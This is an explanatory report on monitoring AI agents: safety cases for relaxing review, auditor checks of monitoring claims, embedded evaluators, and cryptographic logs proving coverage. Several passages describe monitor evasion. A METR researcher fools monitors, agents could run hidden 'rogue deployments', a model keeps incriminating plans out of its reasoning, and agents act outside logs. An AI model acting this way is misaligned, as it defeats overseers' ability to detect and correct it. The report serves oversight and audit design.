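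There is a case for relaxing monitoring step by step, even for dangerous agents. Reviewers' time is limited, and time spent on an agent that has proved reliable can't go to a new one. Too many requests can also make reviewers less careful, so they may catch more harm with fewer checks. Airlines with good engine records can earn permission to fly longer routes, and a company that could never earn lighter monitoring in a similar way would have little reason to collect evidence. thezvi adds that nobody will dare to make a rule strict if it can never be loosened, but he wants a high bar for loosening, particularly when a company has a release waiting.

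One argument for never relaxing monitoring of irreversible harm is that no realistic record can show statistically that a catastrophe is rare enough, and after the first failure it is too late to tighten anything. A model waiting for weaker monitoring would also produce the clean record that persuades people to weaken it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's summary of its findings on Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring had found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than one response in 500,000. Anthropic still urged early customers not to use the model unmonitored where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

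The stricter view is right about automated monitoring of severe, irreversible actions. The monitor costs the wholesaler 10 cents a payment and averts losses of €2.43, so there is little to gain from switching it off. A company can still replace it with a better monitor after running both together. The case for gradually relaxing human review is stronger, as long as the automated check stays in place, because human review is expensive and gets worse when overused.

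The finance director should therefore have the clerk keep phoning about the payments the monitor flags. At €5 each, the calls would cost more than they save only if fewer than about one payment in 97,000 were bad. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the wholesaler would need about six and a half years under the heavy arrangement with no detected fraud.

### A safety case for reviewing one agent less

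The wholesaler has a second agent that reads scanned delivery notes and files each one under the matching order, handling 400 a day, or 100,000 a year. A clerk checks every note at a cost of 25 cents each, or €25,000 a year. Each misfiled note costs about €6 in wasted time. The wholesaler wants to check a random 5% instead, and its safety case has to support the claim that this would add less than €2,000 a year in losses and cause no irreversible harm.

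The record supports the claim about losses. In six months of full review, the clerk found 120 misfiled notes among 50,000. A manager also planted 100 misfiled notes, and the clerk caught 80, so full review catches about 80% of errors. The true error rate is then 120 ÷ (50,000 × 0.8), or 0.3%, which means about 300 misfiled notes a year. Full review catches 240 of them, and a 5% sample would catch 12. The 228 extra errors missed by sampling would cost about €1,370, while the wholesaler would save €23,750 on checking.

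The record can't support the claim about irreversible harm. The clerk has never seen the agent delete a note, but by the rule of three, that is still consistent with seven or eight deletions a year. The wholesaler relies on permissions instead. The agent can add notes to folders but can't delete anything, send email or open the supplier register. IT staff confirmed this by trying each action from the agent's account. The system keeps the original scans for two years, so staff can undo any misfiling.

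The agent's tendencies matter little here, because the worst it could do on purpose is misfile every note. The clerk would notice within a day by checking the 20 sampled notes, which a program picks after the agent has filed them.

The wholesaler also writes down in advance what would reverse the decision:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The clerk finds four or more misfiled notes in four weeks | Full review until staff find and fix the cause |
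| The clerk catches fewer than 13 of the 20 misfiled notes that the manager plants each quarter | A second person checks the sample, and the manager recalculates the error rate |
| The agent deletes a note or gets outside the filing system | Staff suspend the agent |
| The agent gets a new model, a new tool or a new type of document | Full review of the next 10,000 notes |
| Anyone starts using the filed notes to approve payments | Full review until the wholesaler has written a new safety case |

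At the present error rate, the clerk should find about one misfiled note every four weeks. Chance alone would produce four or more in a four-week period only about once in five years. If the error rate rose tenfold, the sample would almost certainly trigger full review within four weeks. If it only tripled, the chance of triggering review would be about one in three in each four-week period, but the delay would cost just €300 a month.

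The condition about payments is the easiest to miss, because the filing agent itself would not have changed. If the payment agent began to treat a filed delivery note as proof that goods had arrived, a note in the wrong folder could release €18,400 for goods that never came. Whoever changes the payment agent therefore has to check which other agents' work it relies on.

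## How auditors, regulators and staff can check monitoring commitments

Suppose the wholesaler asks its bank to let the payment agent make larger transfers, and promises that a strong monitor checks every payment before it is sent. The bank can't see the monitor. Customers and governments are in the same position when an AI developer describes how it watches its own agents.

### Five claims in one promise

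The wholesaler's promise contains five claims:

1. The monitor exists.
2. It covers the stated share of payments, here all of them.
3. It detects what it should.
4. People act on its alerts.
5. It is still running.

A company can get four of these right and the fifth wrong. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers worked for customers but were not running on the contractor platforms. Its offline monitor covered some agents well, but in a company test it missed nearly all of Mythos 5's attack. Staff also dismissed some correct warnings about training environments.

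Each claim needs its own evidence. To confirm that the monitor exists, the bank can watch it flag a test case. To check coverage, the bank can ask for the monitor's verdict on every payment in the bank's own record of transfers. The monitor's records aren't enough for this because they omit payments it never received. A dishonest business could forge the verdicts, but cryptographically signed logs would make that harder. To measure recall, the bank and the wholesaler could plant forged invoices. The time stamps on the alerts would show how quickly the clerk responded.

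Checks that the monitor is still running need to be repeated often, because an auditor who visits on one random day a year has about a 4% chance of arriving during a two-week outage.

### A vague commitment, rewritten

On 3 December 2026, six AI companies agreed with the White House to announce how they would introduce controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could satisfy the quoted wording with one weak monitor that reads 1% of one model's sessions.

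The version below covers the same ground in a form that an outsider could check. The figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Checkable wording | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | An automated monitor reads the tool calls and reasoning of all internal agents, including in training and evaluations | Watch it flag a test case in each setting |
| Coverage | It reads at least 99.9% of sessions, counted from computing bills | Pick 3,000 sessions from the bills and find each in the monitor's records |
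| Detection | It catches at least 80% of attempts to reach systems outside the agent's task, measured again for each new model | Plant 100 attempts |
| Response | A person decides on each severe alert within 30 minutes | Read the time stamps on 60 random alerts |
| Still running | Every platform gets a planted attempt every day, and the auditor hears of any missed one within 24 hours | Compare the schedule with the alerts |

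If the auditor finds all 3,000 sessions, the unmonitored share is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If staff answered all 60 alerts in time, the same rule means that at most about 5% of alerts are answered late. The monitor would have to catch about 88 of the 100 planted attempts to show that its recall is at least 80%. A small team could do all of this in a few weeks, and nearly all of the work is checking records.

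Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach to outside evaluation in general, in which developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This gives developers less freedom, because a precise promise can turn out to be false.

### What each check can reach

Outsiders have seven main ways to check such claims, and few of them reach all five.

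| Check | Exists | Coverage | Detection | Response | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk report | Company's word | Company's word | Company's word | Company's word | Company's word |
| External review of the report | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Procedural audit | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can plant tests | Yes | Yes, while they are there |
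| Incident reports | No | Reveal some gaps | Reveal some misses | Partly | Reveal some outages |
| Subpoenas | Yes | Yes, for the past | Only from existing tests | Yes, for the past | Yes, for the past |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

These ratings assume that the outsider is competent and the company isn't forging its records.

### Risk reports and the conditions for external review

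Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's Risk Reports still largely rely on self-reporting. As a safeguard, Anthropic's policy is to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice a false statement. That wouldn't help with a gap nobody knows about, such as the contractor platforms missing from the February report.

The policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report meets both of these conditions:

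- It covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
- Its public version is "significantly redacted". This means that it omits information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for evaluating the overall risk, so that someone who read only this version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with the conclusions. The chief executive, the official responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can each make this judgment.

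The trust can also request a review of all or part of any report. Anthropic must then arrange the review, and the trust must approve the reviewers, but the result may stay private. The trust has been able to request these reviews since Anthropic revised the policy in April 2026.

The two conditions leave a large gap. A heavily redacted report needs no review if Anthropic thinks its models are still below the threshold, and Anthropic makes that judgment itself. The August report left out details of known weaknesses in the company's monitoring, an omission that an outsider should examine. Anthropic has done more than the policy requires, since METR reviewed the August report's sections on automated research and on misalignment. But a company can stop a voluntary practice, so it would be better to drop the first condition and require a review of every significantly redacted report.

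When the policy requires a review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The company can therefore make its decision before the review is finished, though it says it will try to have the review finished first. METR's two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report, and by then METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

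A review can still improve a report. METR's criticism of the February report's section on automated research led to a second version of the review. METR (2026) published both versions, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

Reviewers can also see evidence that the public can't. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages that the company had removed from the public version. But a reviewer who works from documents may not be able to tell whether the company forgot to mention a platform, even if they can judge whether its argument makes sense.

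Procedural audits cover less. About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but under that policy the firm will not judge "substantive outcomes". Such an audit could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and described its monitoring in them, but Anthropic would still pass if its monitor caught only 10% of the cases it should flag.

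### METR's assessment of four companies

The broadest outside check so far is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used and monitored agents internally and which incidents they had recorded.

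METR concluded that monitoring an agent's reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and they could be disabled or fooled. METR also thought that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it.

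The most informative test took place inside Anthropic, where a METR researcher played a hostile agent and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read an agent's reasoning. METR inferred that the models of the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

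That inference has quickly become less reliable, because it depends on agents writing down their plans, and GPT-6 Astra, a later model, puts less incriminating material in its reasoning. METR expected this kind of change and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. It recommends assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of one model at each release. This is a good idea for monitoring in particular, since one monitoring system may cover many models and can fail between releases.

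The assessment covered the five claims unevenly. METR tested detection directly at Anthropic, but relied mostly on information the other companies provided about their monitoring. It has since filled part of this gap. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

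### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators can watch a model develop in training, follow the decisions about it, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and look for blind spots. They could also pick the 3,000 sessions from the computing bills and plant the 100 attempts, so embedding is the only one of the seven checks that could cover all five claims while the monitor is in use.

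In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto publication but can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that it is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

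The six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal AI tools can read only a tiny part of what its agents do, so they will learn more from testing the monitors than from reading sessions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. For example, if METR planted the same attempts at misbehavior every quarter, the public could see whether the monitors were catching more or fewer of them.

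OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea of embedded evaluators in September, but 凤凰网 reported on 19 October that the company had not published a plan for them.

There are also no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see, how they should report or who should pay them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. It had not published the proposal by 6 December.

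### Auditors who depend on the company's goodwill

Critics of Anthropic's arrangement see a conflict of interest. They point to the auditing industry's own failures and want stronger government regulation instead.

The obvious concern is evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, but it is paying Accenture for its work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but the unit that does the work might not be.

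Access is a harder problem than payment, because even an unpaid evaluator can't work without it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But the most important feature of bank supervision is that a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access after a harsh report or decline to renew it.

METR's record so far is fairly reassuring. It has said that Anthropic didn't adequately support an important conclusion, and it has reported new weaknesses in the monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company has ended its access. But the public can't see what an evaluator decided not to write. A contract that guaranteed access for two years, whatever the evaluator published, would remove much of the worry that evaluators withhold criticism to keep their access, and it wouldn't require a new law.

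### Redactions and the risk of helping attackers

A company has good reasons to keep some facts about its monitoring secret. A thief who knew which software ran without a monitor would use that software, and a future model might learn the same thing from its training data. Sharing the details privately also carries some risk, because every outsider who holds a list of weaknesses is another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

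This is a strong argument for hiding weaknesses the company hasn't fixed, but it hardly applies to summary figures. A customer learns a great deal from reading that a company's monitors cover 97% of its agents' sessions, caught 85 of 100 planted attempts and were down for nine hours last quarter, while a criminal learns little. The company can give the breakdown by platform to an evaluator or regulator instead of publishing it. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend this kind of split for reports on internal use, with the indicators about insider threats going mainly to regulators in confidence.

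Readers also need to know whether the redacted parts matter. Anthropic will disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and try to give a brief reason, but only someone who has seen the redacted text can judge that reason. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything further that was important to the report's conclusions. Every redacted report on monitoring should include a similar statement from someone outside the company.

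### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
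3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This structure is sensible, and its second layer addresses whether a monitor is still running, which most company policies neglect. But the Accord creates no legal duties; Trump called it morally binding.

The companies set dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

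| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members, as an aim | 31 January 2027 |

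As of 6 December, none of these dates had passed. Anthropic seems to have met the commitment on auditors early, through Accenture if "hire" means "pay" and through METR otherwise.

Most of the commitments are easy to check, but checking them reveals little about monitoring. Anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, for example, but Stan points out that the Accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive no findings for a year. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so there could be six different minimums. The Accord would be much more useful if it set a date for the first published audit and required the auditor to address each of the five claims separately.

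### Incident reports and subpoenas

In October 2026 the administration's AI task force told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Some laws already require such reports. Incident reports show where monitoring failed, but only after the failure and only if someone noticed it.

Incident reports would be much better evidence about a company's monitoring if each one stated who discovered the incident and whether the company's monitor had flagged it. Suppose victims and outside researchers discover ten incidents in a year, and the monitor had flagged four of them. The monitor then probably catches closer to 40% than 90% of such incidents, whatever the company's own tests show. This estimate would be rough, but it wouldn't rely on test cases the company chose.

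A subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, can reach records that a company would rather keep private, such as alerts that staff closed without reading or messages about a monitor that someone switched off. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies. Subpoenas are slow, require investigators to know roughly what to ask for, and can't recover records that the company has deleted or never made. For example, Anthropic's contractor platforms had no classifier flags to subpoena.

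### Staff who report problems

Employees are often the first to know that a monitor is off or that nobody reads its alerts. Anthropic lets its staff report suspected breaches of its safety policy anonymously and choose between several recipients. If the report concerns the official responsible for the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must investigate promptly, protect the employee who reported from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could discourage anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

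These rules are good for problems that the leadership wants to fix, but weaker when the leadership is the problem, because the company investigates itself. The company must tell the board about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

Staff can also take concerns to evaluators, but a dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile that outlet can be. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

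The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, even though talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public accounts. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. METR published its findings on OpenAI's monitoring 13 days after the announcement, so the dispute didn't keep them from the public. But some remaining staff will probably now ask a manager before answering an evaluator's question, and that manager may be responsible for the monitor the evaluator is asking about.

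Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues in its risk team. Encouragement is useful, but employees also need to know what they can safely say. Before an evaluator starts work, the company and the evaluator should agree in writing on the subjects staff may discuss without permission. These should include whether monitors are running, what they miss and what happens to their alerts. The company should also have to tell the evaluator if it disciplines anyone over those conversations.

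## How technical records can prove that monitoring took place

An evaluator embedded in an AI company can look up any session in the monitor's records. A bank, a customer or a foreign government usually can't, partly because the sessions contain other people's secrets. Cryptography can partly substitute for this access by letting a company show that its monitor read nearly everything in its agents' logs while revealing only a few hundred log entries. The techniques for this are old and take little computation, but proving which model did the monitoring requires newer methods that can take a great deal.

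### A coverage audit in five steps

Suppose an AI developer's agents take a million actions a day, and the developer says that its monitor reads at least 99% of them. An auditor could check this as follows:

1. For each action, the agent's software writes a numbered log entry with the time and a hash of the full text. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one letter. The monitor writes its own entry under the same number, with its verdict and a hash of the text it read. Each program signs its entries with a secret key, so nobody without that key can forge them.
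2. At midnight, the developer hashes every entry in both logs, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. It sends the auditor this final hash and the number of entries.
3. The auditor draws entry numbers at random.
4. For each number, the developer shows the agent's entry, the monitor's entry and the few hashes that connect them to the final one.
5. The auditor recomputes the final hash, checks the signatures, and checks that both entries contain the same hash of the text.

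The final hash is a commitment, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes as a short fingerprint that locks in a large piece of data. The company can't change the data afterwards, but it can reveal chosen parts and prove that they match. Connecting one entry to the final hash of a million-entry log takes about 20 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. *Right to History* (2026) borrows this technique from the public logs that protect website certificates and applies it to agents' actions. It cites a design that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

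The auditor can complete all five steps without reading any conversation. The developer should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, so that the auditor can't work out short entries by hashing likely guesses. The auditor may still want to read a few full conversations to confirm that the hashes come from real text. If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, the auditor has to read them before then.

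The developer has to commit to its records before the draw, because if it knew the numbers in advance, it could run its monitor only on the actions drawn. The commitment has to include the monitor's entries as well as the agents' log. Otherwise, the developer could run the monitor after the draw and backdate the results. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses the same order for proofs about a language model's calculations. The provider commits to the whole computation before anyone knows which parts it will have to prove.

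### How many entries to draw

An auditor who draws 299 entries at random and finds none missing can say with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%, according to the exact calculation behind the rule of three. A claim of at least 99.9% takes 2,995 draws with none missing. As with other random samples, the size of the log hardly affects these numbers.

A test that allows no missing entries can fail an honest developer. With 299 draws, a developer with a true coverage of 99.9% has a 26% chance of failing. If the auditor makes 473 draws and allows one missing entry, the test supports the same claim of 99% coverage, and this developer passes 92% of the time.

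The auditor has to choose the sample size and the number of missing entries allowed before drawing the sample. If an auditor who found one entry missing from a sample of 299 could then extend it to 473 and still allow one missing entry, a developer whose coverage is just under 99% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A high overall figure can also hide a platform with no monitoring. If a platform produces one in every 1,000 actions, a sample of 299 has only about a one-in-four chance of including any of that platform's actions. This is how an audit could have missed Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the classifiers were off for eleven months. The auditor should therefore draw 299 entries from each platform, which requires a complete list of platforms.

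### Activity that never reached the log

An auditor can sample only entries that are in the log. If the developer's agents took 10% of their actions outside the log, all 2,995 sampled entries could pass while the true coverage was at most 90%. Signatures and commitments don't help, because they protect only the actions that were logged.

Several projects have designed better logs for agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes tamper-evident records that people can replay, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its records on a blockchain, outside the operator's control. Software in common use is far behind these designs. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

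They also tested whether a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, ensures that a log is true. They added one to a programming agent's log, then made the agent's software write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's check. Careful reading wasn't much better. In another set of records, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations without raising many false alarms.

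Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

The remedy that worked was to keep a second record, outside the agent's software, of everything that passed between the software and the model. Dai and colleagues compared the two records and caught 64 of 66 planted alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. They set the comparison rules before any of these records existed, which makes this strong evidence, although the agents did only small programming tasks.

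*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains how an auditor would use a second record. In a hypothetical example, a firm's signed agent log contains three emails to outsiders, all with valid signatures, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. Checking each logged email against the gateway's record would expose any that were never sent, and checking in the other direction exposes the one missing from the log. Without the gateway's record, nobody would have known to investigate the fourth email, but the mismatch doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved, since a person may have used the same account.

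#### Comparing the log with computing use

The wholesaler's bank already has a second record of every transfer it made. An AI developer's internal agents may do most of their work without using anyone else's systems, so the auditor needs another total. The best candidate is computing use, since every step an agent takes requires running a model on a chip.

Suppose the developer's log records 46 billion tokens (the words or parts of words that models read and write) in a month, but the cloud provider's bill implies that the developer's chips processed about 50 billion. The log is then missing about 8%. Failed requests might explain some of the gap, and the developer would have to explain the rest.

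This comparison is much less precise than the random draw. If the auditor can estimate computing use only to within 5%, a log that seems complete could still be missing 5% of the activity. Combined with 2,995 perfect draws, that supports a total coverage of about 95% (0.95 × 0.999), compared with 94% for 299 draws. The auditor should therefore put any extra effort into estimating total computing use more precisely, not into making more draws. If the developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud bill to compare with the log, and the electricity bill is a cruder measure.

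Totals of computing use also can't reveal a small omission. The agent in the Halden fraud did its damage in two minutes, and a hundred unlogged sessions among a million would fall within any meter's margin of error. For dangerous actions, it is better to require the record before the agent can act. The wholesaler's bank could refuse any transfer without a signed verdict from the monitor. The company that supplies the monitor should hold the signing key, because otherwise the wholesaler could sign verdicts without running the monitor.

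### Planted test cases

The random draw measures coverage but not recall, so the auditor also has to plant harmful actions. If the monitor flags 92 of 100, its recall on actions like these is probably between about 85% and 96%. If it flags 920 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 90% and 94%.

The planted cases should arrive by the same route as ordinary work, and the people who run the monitor shouldn't know which they are. Before the test, the auditor can send the company a hash of the full list. When the auditor reveals the list afterwards, the company can check it against the hash to confirm that nobody added or dropped cases after seeing the results. Cases that the monitor misses must do no harm, so a forged invoice, for example, could name a bank account that the auditor controls.

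The company can use the logs to tell why a planted case went undetected. If the monitor logged no entry for the case, the problem is coverage. If it logged the verdict "harmless", the problem is recall, and the company has to improve the monitor rather than connect it to more software.

A single figure can hide weaknesses. The 92 cases caught might be all 50 attempts to steal data and 42 of 50 wrong payments, in which case the recall on payments could be as low as 71%. The auditor also needs the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch all 100 cases. Zhao recommends comparing any detector with one that flags everything. On a benchmark for finding agents with more permissions than they need, a set of rules based on published guidance scored 0.65 out of 1, but flagging every agent scored 0.60. The auditor can get the false-alarm rate from the entries in the coverage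 audit, because nearly all of them should be harmless.

### Proving which program did the monitoring

A valid signature shows that someone with the monitor's key signed the entry. The company might have replaced the strong monitor with a cheap one, or with a program that signs "harmless" every time. Three methods address this:

| Method | What it proves | Extra computing | What the auditor must trust |
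|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded the approved monitor | About 1% in simulations | The chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The promised model gives this verdict on this text | 70 to 95 times the original computation | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
| Re-running the model | The promised model would have written this verdict | One more run per verdict checked | Whoever re-runs it |

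#### Attestation

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from hardware or software about what was run. When the monitor starts, a secure chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor compares this hash with the approved monitor's hash. The system can also release the monitor's signing key only to a program with the approved hash, so each signed verdict must have come from that program.

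This is the most practical of the three methods today. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a design that combines secure Nvidia H100 chips with occasional cryptographic checks. In simulations, the design kept 99% of normal speed and added about 7 cents per query. That is a small cost for a monitor that guards large payments, but it is more than the wholesaler's monitor costs to run.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, the software built into the chip, and the chip's resistance to attackers who infer secrets from signals such as its timing or power use. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia doesn't promise the H100 can withstand sophisticated physical attacks. This gap matters more in an audit than in ordinary security because the company under audit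 may have the chips in its own building. Attestation also can't show that all the agents' activity reached the monitor, so it doesn't replace the comparison with computing use.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The developer could commit to its monitor's weights and then prove that this model, given the text with a certain hash, produces the verdict in the log. The auditor would see neither the text nor the weights, and wouldn't have to trust the chip.

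Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a response. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that it can handle a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens a second on one H100. It works on passages of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the next token. Checking one token might suit a monitor that gives a one-word verdict, but many agent sessions are far longer than 1,024 tokens.

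Proofs are still very slow and expensive to produce. Song puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast system needs to read the same text, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range. Proofs are slow partly because they have to account for every intermediate value in the model and use exact arithmetic, which AI chips aren't built for. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running the agents, as at OpenAI, and proving costs 80 times as much as monitoring, then proving every verdict would cost 16 times as much as running the agents.

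The developer can afford these proofs if it proves only verdicts that the auditor draws at random. Proving 299 verdicts out of a million would add about 2% to the cost of monitoring. With Solberg's own system, it costs 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token request through a 32-billion-parameter model, so 299 proofs would cost about $19. Each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them could reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits open-weight monitors. The developer would also have to run a version of the monitor that uses only whole numbers, which chose the same next token as the original model in only 86% of cases on a standard text.

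Some methods need less computation but prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all of a model's intermediate values and reveals only a few random paths through them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a similar computation with an older system, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about how differently two models behave. Song's system also checks random parts, and at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the words in a response without being caught. That may be acceptable to a customer checking that an expensive model wrote an essay, but it's no use for a monitor that writes a page of reasoning and then a one-word verdict, because the company could change the verdict.

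A proof doesn't show when the monitor ran. The developer could wait until after the auditor's draw to compute the verdict, so the verdict still has to be in the log that the developer committed to before the draw.

#### Re-running the model

Inference verification is any check that a particular model produced a given output. The simplest form is to run the model again and compare the outputs. The same model may not reproduce its output exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and a tiny difference can change a word.

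*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) largely solved this problem. Models choose words partly at random, so the verifier uses the same random seed as the provider and checks each token in turn. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, and the remaining differences are usually small. Providers commonly compress models to save money, and the method detected compression to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. The method costs the provider nothing extra.

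A monitor's verdicts are hard to verify because a weak monitor and a strong one will both answer "harmless" nearly every time. A second method from Karvonen and colleagues suits these verdicts better. The provider saves a compressed sample of the model's internal calculations, and the verifier compares it with its own sample. This method detected the same compression within about two to four tokens.

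The verifier needs the model's weights and the full text, which most outsiders can't have. It also needs closely matching software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that some programs skip the random choice when only one word is possible, which puts the two runs out of sync. Re-running therefore works best for evaluators inside the company, or for monitors built on open-weight models.

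### Anthropic's signed token traffic

Anthropic has begun to use some of these methods internally. The 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company now signs all internal token traffic, the text that passes to and from its models. The signatures have detected one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Anthropic also built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs came from a specific set of model weights.

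Anthropic now calls this project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference". It wants to be confident that nobody has altered the text, and thinks it can do this in several ways without a full cryptographic proof. The change is sensible, given how much computation proofs take. But an outsider may not accept a check that satisfies Anthropic's own security staff, because the outsider would have to trust the people running it. Anthropic has published no error rate or cost for the prototype.

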